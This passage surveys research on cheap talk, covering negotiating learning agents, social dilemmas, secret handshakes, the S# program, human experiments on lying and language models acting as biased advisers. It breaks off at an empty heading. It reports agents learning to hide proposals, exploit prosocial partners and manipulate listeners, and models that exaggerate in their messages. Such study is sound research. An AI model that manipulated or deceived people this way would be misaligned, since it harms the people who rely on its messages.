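Noukhovitch and colleagues tried to reproduce the results with the symbol channel and could not. An earlier outside attempt, ASAPP Research's *emergent-comms-negotiation* (2017), also did not match them. Its prosocial agents scored about 0.83 with symbols only and at least 0.90 without communication, the reverse of the original ranking. That attempt was unfinished and some scores were still rising, so it is weak evidence against the original. It does show that scores can depend heavily on the exploration setting. Self-interested agents with both channels scored about 0.25 under one setting and at least 0.80 after the programmers reduced exploration.

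Self-interested agents may have ended up silent because they never found a code that would have benefited them both. Alternatively, at least one of them may have done better when nobody communicated, and learned to keep things that way.

Several facts favour a failure to learn as the explanation. Agents that start without a code face the joint exploration problem that Eccles and colleagues studied. This problem is harder for self-interested agents than for prosocial ones, because when a sender reveals something useful, its partner may get all the benefit. The prosocial pairs with both channels missed a better solution even though their interests were identical, which shows that this kind of training can miss one. ASAPP Research's results also varied widely with the exploration settings.

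There is more direct evidence that agents learn to stay silent. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that A, the agent that moves first, comes out ahead when the agents exchange no information. In a further test where the agents could mask their proposals, A learned to hide its own. This is hard to explain as a failure to find a code, because proposals have a meaning from the start and A's partner could already read them.

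Whether silence benefits either agent depends on how often each one wins. With visible proposals, each self-interested agent gets roughly 60% of the pool's value to it, judging from the joint score of 0.87. If silent agents take turns winning everything, as Cao and colleagues observed, each averages about 50%, so both would do better by negotiating and their silence looks like a mistake. But if one agent wins nearly every time, it would lose up to 40% of the pool's value by negotiating, so only the other would want to talk.

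The random time limit may itself favour A. If the limit follows the distribution that Cao and colleagues describe, it is even about 54% of the time, which gives B the last turn. B must then accept A's latest proposal or get nothing. Even a slight difference could matter during learning, because an agent that has the last turn more often has more reason to learn to accept early.

Noukhovitch and colleagues then changed the rule for ending a game. Under the new rule, self-interested agents learned to communicate in a way that benefited both, even though each still learned only from its own reward. The new rule changed what an agent could gain by talking, so the original rule must have caused at least part of the earlier failure to communicate.

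The two accounts are compatible, however. Under the new rule the agents' total reward was low and their learning was chaotic, so better incentives did not make the code easy to find. Similarly, agents in the circular game communicated under moderate conflict, but the reported results came from the best of many settings. These results show that self-interested agents can learn to use cheap talk, but not that they usually will when it would benefit them.

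### Common interest by construction

The prosocial pairs succeed for a simpler reason. Their shared reward gives them a common interest in any game, so they solve an allocation problem rather than bargain. Each agent has half of the data, much like the players in Lewis's signalling game. B reveals its values because doing so raises its own reward, and A acts on them for the same reason.

Prosocial training therefore shows that agents can invent a code for this task and that the task is not too hard for these networks. It cannot show that agents learn to bargain honestly by learning to cooperate, because the designer removed the conflict of interest before training began. Cao and colleagues give a general reward formula, αR_A + βR_B, in which β is the weight that A gives to B's reward, but they tested only β = 0 and β = 1. Theory suggests that partial communication should occur at values in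 between, so a claim that language *requires* cooperation would need to be tested there.

### When a prosocial agent meets a selfish one

A prosocial agent is easy to exploit because its reward counts its partner's points as much as its own. If a self-interested partner demands the whole pool, the prosocial agent is rewarded for all the partner's points if it accepts, and gets nothing if it refuses and time runs out. It has a reason to hold out for items it values more than its partner does, but not to insist on a fair share.

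Cao and colleagues tested this by training one agent against a community of ten others, with either one or five prosocial members and the rest self-interested. Each batch of games paired the agent with a random member of the community, and both learned from those games. In some runs, the agent received a label identifying its current partner. After training, it played only against the prosocial members. The table gives the share of its maximum possible reward that a self-interested agent obtained, first as A and then as B.

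| Prosocial members | Name tags | Proposals only | Symbols only | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.76 |
| 1 | yes | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 1.00 |
| 5 | no | 0.82 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.88 |
| 5 | yes | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

An agent with name tags took between 95% and 100% of the most it could earn. The tags did not show which partners were prosocial, so the agent inferred this from how they bargained, and its internal representations of the ten partners clustered by reward scheme. With only the symbol channel, it took at least 97% even without tags. This fits the argument about hidden proposals, because its partners could not see how little it was leaving them. The agent did not need to lie to get these results, and the self-interested agents' symbols had no meaning that would have let them lie.

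A prosocial agent in the same position developed a code with its partners in one arrangement, which had five prosocial members, symbols only and no name tags. The joint reward was 0.98. The pairs used the symbols quite differently, although they all included the same agent. When the agent had name tags, no code appeared. Cao and colleagues suspect that it used the tags to recognise prosocial partners and then ignored what they sent.

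*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) later used a version of the bargaining game without talk, in which both agents know all the values and each makes a single proposal. Agents trained on a shared reward did well with each other but lost out to selfish ones. Prosocial agents can therefore be exploited even without hidden values or talk.

### Agents that already have a language

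Cao and colleagues' agents had to invent their code, met only once, and never learned what the other had wanted. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues changed all three conditions in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) by using language models, which can write plain English.

Their games replace acceptance with a sharing rule. If the agents' total requests for an item don't exceed the supply, each gets what it asked for. Otherwise they divide the item in proportion to their requests. Suppose there are ten hats and ten books. A hat is worth 10 to the first agent and 1 to the second, and a book is worth 1 to the first and 10 to the second. If each asks only for its favourite, both earn 100. If both ask for everything, they split each item equally and earn 55. If one asks for everything and the other asks only for its favourite, the first earns 105 and the other earns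 50. In a single round, an agent earns more by asking for more, whatever its partner does, but both earn less when both do it than when neither does.

In a version called Trust-and-Split, the agents divide coins, and each holds a private rock-paper-scissors hand that determines how much it values them. The agents take turns sending one message each, then make their proposals. Before the next round, they see each other's hands and proposals, so an agent that was lied to about a hand finds out and can retaliate. Cao and colleagues had hoped that these conditions would make talk trustworthy.

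Piche and colleagues trained several open-weight models by reinforcement learning, rewarding each agent only for its own payoff. Average rewards fell to the level of greedy play in every game, including the one with messages. An agent that always asks for everything does not need to know its partner's hand, so it has no reason to use a shared language to ask about it. The trained agents also exploited OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which played too cooperatively when it used little reasoning. The games were repeated, so agents could have retaliated, but ordinary self-interested training did not teach them to.

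Piche and colleagues got better results with Advantage Alignment, the method of Duque and colleagues. It relies on the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action turned out than the agent expected on average. In round t, an agent learns from its own advantage A¹ plus an extra term that contains its partner's advantage A²:

A¹_t + βγ (Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} A¹_k) A²_t.

Here β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ, a number below 1, gives less weight to the distant past. If recent rounds have gone well for the agent, the sum in brackets is positive, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that help its partner. If they have gone badly, the sum is negative, and the agent learns to act against its partner's interest. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Duque and colleagues' agents came to play much like *tit-for-tat*, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying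 the other player's last move.

Language models trained this way earned a higher combined reward in all three of Piche and colleagues' games. A greedy learner trained against one with a fixed policy failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation. Unlike a prosocial agent, such a model does not value its partner's reward in itself, and supports the partner only while the exchange has been going well for the model. Training requires both agents' rewards, although the finished model sees only its own.

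## Messages in social dilemmas

The sharing games in which Piche and colleagues' language models learned to ask for everything are *social dilemmas*. Each player gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but they all do better if nobody is selfish than if everybody is. The simplest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives Ann's payoff and then Bob's.

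| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose they play once and Bob promises to cooperate. His promise can change only p, the probability that Ann gives to his cooperating. If she cooperates, she expects 3p. If she defects, she expects 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting is better by 1 + p, so she defects even if she is certain that he will keep his word, and she gains more by defecting the more she trusts him. Bob faces the same payoffs, so he breaks his promise. In Aumann's stag hunt, the only difficulty was that Calliope had no reason to believe what she heard, but here believing the message would not lead to cooperation as long as both players care only about their payoffs.

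Repetition can change this. Suppose that after each round there is an 80% chance of another, so Ann and Bob play five rounds on average. Each either always defects or follows a *trigger strategy*, cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for good. Two trigger players each earn 3 a round, or 15 on average over the whole game. A player who always defects against a trigger player gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 9 on average.

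| | Bob follows the trigger strategy | Bob always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann follows the trigger strategy | 15, 15 | 4, 9 |
| Ann always defects | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

This is a stag hunt. Ann now does best to cooperate if she thinks there is more than a 1/7 chance that Bob will follow the trigger strategy, so a promise from Bob can persuade her to cooperate, and he does best to keep it if he expects her to believe him. Aumann's objection still applies, because Bob also gains from being believed if he plans to defect (9 instead of 5). The promise is still not binding, but Ann can now respond if Bob breaks it. If the chance of another round is below 1/2, the gain from getting 5 by defecting at once outweighs the later losses, and promises are useless again.

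### The secret handshake

Ann and Bob calculate their best moves, whereas evolutionary models are used to study whether a costless signal can help cooperators spread through a population. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, imagined a mutant who gives a signal, now known as a secret handshake, and behaves differently towards anyone who gives it too. The table shows what three strategies earn in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

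| Strategy | Against a silent defector | Against a handshaker | Against a mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent defector: no signal, always defects | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Handshaker: signals, cooperates only with those who signal | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Mimic: signals, always defects | 1 | 5 | 1 |

1. At first everybody is a silent defector and earns 1.
2. A few handshakers appear. They lose nothing against silent defectors and earn 3 from each other. If they make up a tenth of the population, they average 1.2 against the others' 1, so they spread.
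3. A mimic appears. It earns 5 from every handshaker and never does worse than a handshaker against any opponent, so mimics replace the handshakers.
4. With no handshakers left, giving the signal has no effect on anybody's payoff. Silent defectors do as well as mimics, and the population can drift back to where it began.

Robson concluded that populations can reach the better outcome only temporarily. An appendix to *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) describes the same pattern, with "defective handshakers" ending cooperation and plain defectors then returning the population to its starting point.

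In the stag hunt, step 3 fails because mimics cannot spread among handshakers. With Aumann's payoffs, handshakers who hunt stag together earn 9 each, while a mimic who gives the signal and then hunts rabbits earns only 8 from them. The population therefore moves permanently from hunting rabbits to hunting stag. The handshake needs a signal that nobody is using yet, because newcomers cannot recognise each other if the existing population already uses every message. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) credits this point to Wärneryd and Schlag, among others.

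The contrast between the two games also appears when signals have a cost. In the simulations of *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), cooperation became almost universal in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma it persisted, but defection was more common.

Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, allowed a new handshake to appear that the mimics do not know. Play can then cycle between cooperation and defection indefinitely. They calculated that as mutations become extremely rare, cooperation occurs half the time on average, although the abstract of the 2001 published version gives only "a positive fraction of the time". In simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation sometimes lasted a long time. It did better when the payoff from mutual cooperation was much higher than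 from mutual defection and when the gain from exploiting a cooperator was small, though raising that gain sometimes increased cooperation.

Robson thought the handshake seemed to make cooperation "ultimately inevitable" in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This may be because a mimic who always defects gets 9 from a trigger player, while trigger players get 15 from each other, as the second table above shows. But "inevitable" may be too strong, because players who cooperate unconditionally earn just as much in a population of trigger players, and they could become common enough for defectors to do well by exploiting them.

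Players in a repeated game can also use their moves as signals. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017) studied computer strategies competing in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two of those that best resisted invasion had evolved handshakes, in which they defected at least once as a signal and then cooperated with opponents that used the same strategy. This is not cheap talk, because defecting affects both players' payoffs. Since the handshake reduced payoffs, evolution favoured strategies that defected as few times as possible.

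### Random changes of strategy

If cooperation comes and goes in cycles, its average level depends on how quickly each new wave starts and how far it spreads. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated such cycles in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, using a *donation game*, a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost to give the other player a larger benefit. Before acting, each player either signals an intention to cooperate or stays silent. A strategy specifies whether to signal, what to do if the other player signals, and what to do if the other is silent, so there are eight strategies, four of which largely determine the results. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025), the model's predecessor, used the same eight.

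| Strategy | Signals? | If the other signals | If the other is silent | Pays a reasoning cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent defector | no | defects | defects | no |
| Conditional cooperator | yes | cooperates | defects | yes |
| Unconditional cooperator | yes | cooperates | cooperates | no |
| "Specious" cooperator | no | defects | cooperates | yes |

Each of the 2,500 players plays only with its neighbours, of which it has about four. From time to time each player updates its strategy. With probability μ, the *exploration rate*, it adopts one of the eight strategies at random. Otherwise it picks a random neighbour and is likely to copy that neighbour's strategy if it earned more. The randomness affects only which strategy a player adopts, and every signal arrives intact.

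Conditional cooperators signal and cooperate only with other signallers. The signal works as a handshake, which lets them invade a population of silent defectors in the way Robson described. Unconditional cooperators then replace them, because they earn the same from fellow signallers without the reasoning cost. But unconditional cooperators also cooperate with silent players, so specious cooperators exploit them by staying silent and defecting against signallers. Specious cooperators cooperate with other silent players, which makes silence a second handshake. Silent defectors exploit this by staying silent and defecting, and the cycle starts again.

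Song and colleagues tried exploration rates from 0.00001 to about 0.18. Cooperation was highest at about 0.001, a rate at which two or three of the 2,500 players adopt a random strategy in each round of updates.

| Exploration rate | What happened in the sample runs |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | Defection persisted |
| 0.0001 | Large waves of cooperation, with long periods of defection between them |
| 0.001 | Waves that were still large and came more often |
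| 0.01 and 0.1 | Small, rapid fluctuations |

A lone conditional cooperator surrounded by silent defectors earns less than they do, because it incurs the reasoning cost and has nobody to cooperate with. It usually disappears unless a neighbour copies it, so at very low rates of random strategy change a wave of cooperation may never start. Once a group forms, the conditional cooperators on its edge shield the others from defectors. At high rates, random newcomers break up such groups before they can grow. At the highest rates, average cooperation rises again towards 50%, but only because half of all randomly chosen actions are cooperative.

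The best exploration rate was about the same on a grid and on two other networks where players had similar numbers of neighbours. When any player could meet any other, cooperation failed without exploration and barely rose with it. On networks where a few players had very many neighbours, cooperation was nearly complete without exploration, and exploration only reduced it. Exploration also did little when the payoff from defecting or the reasoning cost was too high.

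The reasoning cost means that the signalling is not pure cheap talk, because a player who signals and then defects incurs the cost, while one who signals and always cooperates does not. Song and colleagues think that a moderate cost helps cooperation by weeding out such deceivers. In this respect it acts as a lying cost, so the results may not hold for agents that can deceive as easily as they can tell the truth. The model also assumes a fixed network, a single signal and the same exploration rate for all players.

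### Paying agents to influence each other

The players in these models choose among a few fixed strategies. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) instead trained neural networks in two dilemmas that unfold over many moves. In both, five agents move around a map and get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. An agent can also fire a beam, which makes it lose 1 and takes 50 from its target. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if some agent cleans a river, and an agent cannot harvest while cleaning. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster where more apples are left, so agents that pick too quickly destroy the supply.

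In one experiment, each agent also sent a symbol at every step, which the others received at the next step. Jaques and colleagues rewarded an agent when its symbol changed what the others did. The reward uses the measure that Lowe and colleagues call the causal influence of communication, but it is calculated for the one symbol the agent sent and added up over all listeners, rather than averaged over all the agent's symbols. The training program compares each listener's probable actions after that symbol with its average behavior across all the symbols the agent could have sent, weighted by how likely the agent was to send each one. Suppose a listener heads for the river nine times in ten after x and one time in ten after y. If the speaker sends both equally often, either symbol earns it 0.53 bits from this listener. If it sends x only one time in ten, x earns 1.79 bits and y earns 0.04,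 so the reward is largest for an unusual symbol that changes what the listener does.

The part of each network that chose actions learned only from the agent's own apples and fines. The part that chose symbols learned from a weighted sum of that reward and the influence reward. Jaques and colleagues report these total rewards for the group at the end of training:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
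| Ordinary agents, no symbols | 89 | 485 |
| Symbols, with a reward for influence through them | 166 | 951 |
| No symbols, with a reward for influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |

According to the learning curves, agents that had symbols but no influence reward did worse than those with both for most of training. Symbols were not essential, however, since agents rewarded for influencing others through their actions did slightly better in both games. One such agent moved only when going after an apple, so others that could not see the apples could tell from its movements whether there were any.

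These results come from the best settings found, with five runs each. Jaques and colleagues left out runs of Harvest in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because one fewer picker makes the total misleadingly high.

They give two reasons to think that the listeners benefited. First, a listener's actions are trained only on its own reward, so it should learn to ignore a symbol that does not help it. Second, across 100 training runs with different settings in each game, agents that others influenced more tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Influence was also rare, rising above its average in fewer than 10% of steps, which suggests that listeners responded selectively.

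But a message can influence a listener without helping it. The influence reward contains no term for the listener's payoff, so a false message that sends an agent to an empty orchard earns the speaker as much as a true one that sends it to a full orchard. Only the listener's learning stops this, and learning can lag, as it did for the manipulated sender in Noukhovitch and colleagues' circular game. The correlation may mean only that better-trained agents both listen more and collect more apples. When Eccles and colleagues tried a reward for influence in their digit task, it produced no useful code. Jaques and colleagues accept that influence through actions need not be cooperative, but add that their speakers had no reason to lie because they would have lost influence over time. That might not hold if agents met only once.

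The influence reward also changes the speaker's incentives. In the best setting for Cleanup, the agent's own apples had no weight in training the symbols. The part of the network that spoke therefore had no incentive to deceive other agents about apples, unlike Crawford and Sobel's biased sender. The experiment shows that agents can learn to communicate in a social dilemma when the designer rewards them for influencing others, but it doesn't show whether self-interested speakers would do so.

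### A program with ready-made phrases

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, gave a learning program a set of English phrases to use in repeated games with people, whereas Jaques and colleagues' agents had to invent their code. They first compared 25 existing algorithms on the 144 types of game in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. The best algorithm, S++, cooperated well with copies of itself, but in four games with people, the two sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. People did no better with each other. Crandall and colleagues then added speech to S++ to create S#.

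Before play starts, S# uses the payoffs to calculate a range of possible compromises. In the prisoner's dilemma above, these include 3 each, 5 for one player and 0 for the other, and taking turns to get the 5. It then builds a set of strategies, or *experts*, around five of the compromises. Some play their part in the compromise. Others are trigger strategies, which punish a partner who departs from it until the partner is worse off for doing so. With these payoffs, this takes two rounds of punishment, because a defector gets 5 + 1 + 1 over three rounds instead of 3 + 3 + 3.

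During play, S# updates an estimate of the payoff it can achieve, considers only experts that might achieve it, and follows one for several rounds before choosing again. If its partner proposes a plan, S# first considers experts that fit the proposal.

Each expert also comes with a small chart that links events in the game to phrases. A trigger strategy proposes a deal and threatens punishment, praises a partner who complies, complains about one who does not, and offers forgiveness after punishing. S# had 19 such messages. It stops talking when its partner repeatedly ignores its proposals, and it listens less to a partner who does not follow through on their own proposals.

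In the final study, 66 people played three repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, against each other or S# without being told which. The people had to use the same preset messages as S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many people could not tell whether their partner was human, although S# sent more threats and insults and people sent more praise.

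An earlier experiment, reported in *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner* (Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues, 2015), shows which kind of talk mattered. People played 54 rounds of a maze game with prisoner's dilemma payoffs. A small robot spoke for a version of S++ that could not understand replies. Sometimes it only commented on what had happened, and sometimes it also announced plans, promises and threats. The table shows how many of the 12 pairs in each group were mainly cooperating by the end.

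| Pair | Pairs cooperating, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Two people, no talk | 3 |
| Two people, free conversation | 12 |
| Person and program, no talk | 5 |
| Person and program, comments on past rounds | 5.5 |
| Person and program, comments and plans | 9.5 |

Comments alone made almost no difference, so the gain seems to have come from talk about the future. However, the groups were small, and the people who heard the robot also knew they were playing against a machine, while those who played in silence did not.

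Very little of S#'s honesty was learned. Its designers wrote the phrases, decided which events should trigger them, and linked each announcement to the strategy the program was following. In Neuroscience News, Crandall described S# as "programmed to not lie". S# mainly learned which expert to choose, and that choice depended on having both players' payoffs from the start.

The people had the same phrases and payoffs, but their messages were not tied to their plans in this way. Crandall told Neuroscience News that about half of them lied at some point. Many also abandoned cooperation after establishing it, which almost always lowered their own payoffs. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had kept their word and stuck to cooperation, with everything else unchanged, pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# programs.

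## People and language models in cheap talk games

The people in Crandall and colleagues' games understood every phrase they could send or receive. Because such players don't have to invent a code, the payoffs are the likely reason if they convey less than they could. If they convey more than any equilibrium allows, something other than the payoffs must explain it, such as the ordinary meaning of the words or a reluctance to lie.

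### With and without words

Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) survey laboratory experiments on strategic information transmission and describe two studies by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle that compare players with and without meaningful messages. In the 1998 study, six senders and six receivers changed partners for 20 rounds. There were two states, sender and receiver had the same payoffs, and the two messages had no agreed meaning. Pairs succeeded 48% of the time in the first round, no better than guessing, and 95% of the time in the last. Everybody could see how senders had used the messages in earlier rounds. When the experimenters withheld this history, players had developed much less of a shared code by round 20.

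The 2001 study used a game with three states, five actions and players whose interests only partly aligned. Some students had meaningless symbols to use as messages. Others had the numbers 1 to 5, which matched the labels of the actions, so a message could serve as a recommendation. Both groups communicated, but the students with numbers did so more clearly.

In one of these games, the sender wants the receiver to recognise state 1 when it occurs, but in state 2 she would rather have him believe that the state is 1 than know the truth. No equilibrium includes the action she wants most in state 1. Yet when students used numbers as messages, receivers took that action every time the state was 1 in the last five of 40 rounds. Senders in state 2 often sent the same message, but not often enough to stop receivers from believing it. With meaningful messages, people had settled into sharing more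 information than equilibrium predicts.

### Five states and four levels of bias

The best-known test of Crawford and Sobel's theory on people is *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003). The figures below come from this working paper, not the later journal version (Cai and Wang, 2006).

The state s is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, each equally likely, and the receiver picks an action a from 1 to 9. With a bias of b, the payoffs in points are

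receiver: 110 − 10 |a − s|^1.4

sender: 110 − 10 |a − s − b|^1.4

The sender's message was a sentence announcing the number she had received, but she could announce a false one. She could also be vague by choosing several numbers and having the computer send one of them at random. The players were mostly undergraduates in Los Angeles. In each round they got a new role and a partner they had not played before. Afterwards both partners saw the state, the message, the action and the payoffs.

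Cai and Wang measured the correlations between state, message and action, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Each cell below gives the correlation predicted by the most informative equilibrium, then the observed correlation.

| Bias | States that share a message in equilibrium | State and message | Message and action | State and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none (full revelation) | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
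| 1.2 | 1 and 3; 5, 7 and 9 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 3, 5, 7 and 9 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | all (babbling) | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, every correlation falls as the bias grows. At every bias above 0.5, the students' messages revealed more about the state than equilibrium allows, and receivers followed the messages more closely than in equilibrium. But the correlation between state and action (last column), which measures how much information reached the decision, is below the equilibrium figure at the three smaller biases and above it only at a bias of 4.

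The predicted correlations between state and message are also somewhat low. Cai and Wang assume that a sender who wants to convey "1 or 3" has the computer pick one of the two numbers at random, which lowers the predicted correlation. If she could name the whole group, the predictions would be 0.87 and 0.71 instead of 0.75 and 0.50, and the observed 0.73 at a bias of 2 would barely exceed the prediction. The shortfall in the last column is not robust. In two further sessions, where players lost fewer points for errors, the correlation between what the sender knew and the action at a bias of 2 was 0.76 and 0.77, both above the prediction. The solid evidence of over-communication is at a bias of 4, where the only equilibrium is babbling and the predicted correlation is therefore zero.

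In one of those further sessions, the computer replaced the sender's information with a random number in a tenth of cases. If receivers had believed the messages out of respect for an expert, this should have made them more sceptical, but it had no noticeable effect.

### What the receivers lost

The 580 messages that senders sent at a bias of 4 show how the talk worked.

| Number announced | Times sent | Average true state | Average action |
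|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Receivers knew that senders exaggerated, but they discounted the messages slightly too little. On hearing 7 they chose 4.8 on average, but the average state behind a 7 was only 4.1. They made the same mistake with 5 and 9. Receivers earned 65.8 points a round on average, less than the 71.6 they would have earned by ignoring the messages and always choosing 5. Senders earned 36.9, compared with 29.5 under babbling. The average over both roles was almost exactly what equilibrium predicts, but senders gained at receivers' expense, which Noukhovitch and colleagues would call manipulation.

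Cai and Wang calculate what different kinds of player would have earned against the students in their longest session. A sender who always told the truth would have averaged 22.8 points, less than half the 48.7 points of one who always said 9. A receiver who believed everything would have averaged 58.2, while the best possible receiver, who knew how the students used each number, would have averaged 76.6.

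The students had time to notice this, but they did not change much. Over 31 rounds at a bias of 4, neither payoffs nor correlations moved towards equilibrium, and the correlation between state and message was higher in the last six rounds (0.34) than in the first five (0.24). In a 2001 study by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle, senders did become less revealing and receivers less gullible, but those students played for 60 rounds and could see how the whole group had behaved, which makes learning easier.

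Blume, Lai and Lim find the same excess in other experiments. In one by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, sellers knew the quality of an asset and buyers did not, and their interests conflicted so strongly that talk should have conveyed nothing. Talk did increase trade, but mainly because gullible buyers believed optimistic claims and bid too much. Talk had a better result in a bargaining experiment by Valley, Thompson and others, in which buyer and seller each knew only their own valuation of the goods. When the two could talk, they realised more of the possible gains from trade than any equilibrium permits, with or without talk.

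### Disliking lies, or not thinking far enough ahead

One explanation for this is that people dislike lying, an idea Kartik formalizes with lying costs. The other is that people reason only a step or two ahead, starting from the assumption that messages are literally true.

Economists call the second idea *level-k reasoning*. At level 0, senders tell the truth and receivers believe it. A level-1 sender expects to be believed, so with a bias of 4 she adds 4 to the state, up to the maximum of 9. A level-1 receiver expects this exaggeration and corrects for it. A level-2 sender expects the correction and always says 9, so a level-2 receiver ignores her and chooses 5. Exaggeration and discounting follow each other as in the biased adviser's game, except that each player stops at some level. Messages carry information only because some players stop before level 2.

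Cai and Wang assigned each of the 32 students in the long session to a level if more than 60% of their choices fitted it. "Best reply" in the table means the choice that would have earned the most against the students' actual behaviour.

| Type | As senders | As receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Level 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Level 2 | 10 | 11 |
| Best reply | 4 | 9 |
| No clear type | 8 | 6 |

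Only two senders were consistently truthful, so if people dislike lying, the dislike was rarely strong enough to outweigh a bias this large. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar over-communication among Taiwanese subjects and also sorted them into levels.

The evidence for the level-k account is weaker than the table suggests. Level-2 senders and best-replying senders send different messages only in state 1. The account's predictions also depend on what it assumes about students without a clear type. If they behave like level-0 players half of the time, telling the truth or believing what they hear, and choose at random otherwise, the predicted correlation between state and message is 0.39, close to the 0.38 observed in that session. If they behave like level-1 players the other half of the time, the predicted correlation is 0.53. Cai and Wang call this analysis inconclusive.

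The best-known evidence that people dislike lying comes from Uri Gneezy's *Deception* (2005). In his experiment, the sender knew two ways of dividing some money between herself and the receiver, who knew neither. She sent him a message saying which one would earn him more, and he then chose. She earned more if he picked the option that was worse for him, so she could profit by lying. For comparison, other people chose between the same divisions without sending a message.

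| Sender's gain from the lie | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied | People who took the selfish option outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

In each case, many more people were willing to take the money than to lie for it, so concern for the other person cannot explain all of the honesty. Senders lied least when a small gain for themselves would cost the receiver a lot. About 78% of receivers followed the advice.

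Gneezy's receivers, however, did not know what either option paid, so they could not work out the sender's motives. His game is therefore a good test of whether people will lie when a lie is likely to work, but a poor model of the biased adviser, whose listener knows exactly how she is biased. Blume, Lai and Lim credit Gneezy with starting the research on lying but leave that research out of their survey, which covers only games whose rules are public and in which both players act strategically.

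Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, tested the two explanations in an experiment that used team decisions and included both strategic and non-strategic communication. In the great majority of cases, senders who told the truth strategically were also making the best reply to their beliefs, meaning they expected honesty to earn them the most. This suggests that beliefs explain most of the truth-telling in games like Cai and Wang's, though the behavior of Gneezy's senders shows that some people also dislike lying.

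Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, report a trend that also points towards beliefs. Two senders with privately known preferences advised one receiver, and both revealed too much by exaggerating consistently. The exaggeration grew over time, and communication began to unravel. We would expect this trend from people who gradually learn that others discount their claims, but a fixed dislike of lying would not by itself produce it.

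Both explanations require a shared language. People can dislike lying only if their messages have meanings, and level-k reasoning starts from a message's literal meaning.

### Language models as advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave language models the sender's role in the simple version of Crawford and Sobel's game, with biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. They told each model its bias and the true state to six decimal places, and asked it for one short message. One version of the prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one told it that accurate and honest communication was important. Every model got the same 200 states in each condition. They first tested four models that answer directly, then four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and collected 39,569 messages in total.

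The table compares how much information the messages revealed to how much is revealed in the most informative equilibrium. The score is the mutual information between the state and the receiver's action as a share of the maximum, so 1 means full revelation and 0 means babbling.

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
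| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages. The other models revealed slightly less as the bias rose, which is the direction the theory predicts, but they still revealed far more than it predicts. It made almost no difference whether the prompt stressed payoff or honesty.

The models typically sent a bare number equal to the state plus the bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of this sum. With a bias of 0.12 and a state of 0.30, the message would be 0.42. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the state exactly, but one who takes the number as the state will choose 0.42, the action the sender wants. The models were playing level 1, like eight of the 32 students in Cai and Wang's long session. They were far more precise than the students and showed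 almost no spread across levels.

This is not an equilibrium, because a sender who expected the discount would exaggerate more. It is also not obviously honest, although the study's title calls the advisers truthful. The prompt did not say what a number in a message should refer to, so 0.42 could be a false claim about the state or a recommendation of exactly the action the sender prefers.

### A receiver that could not be fooled

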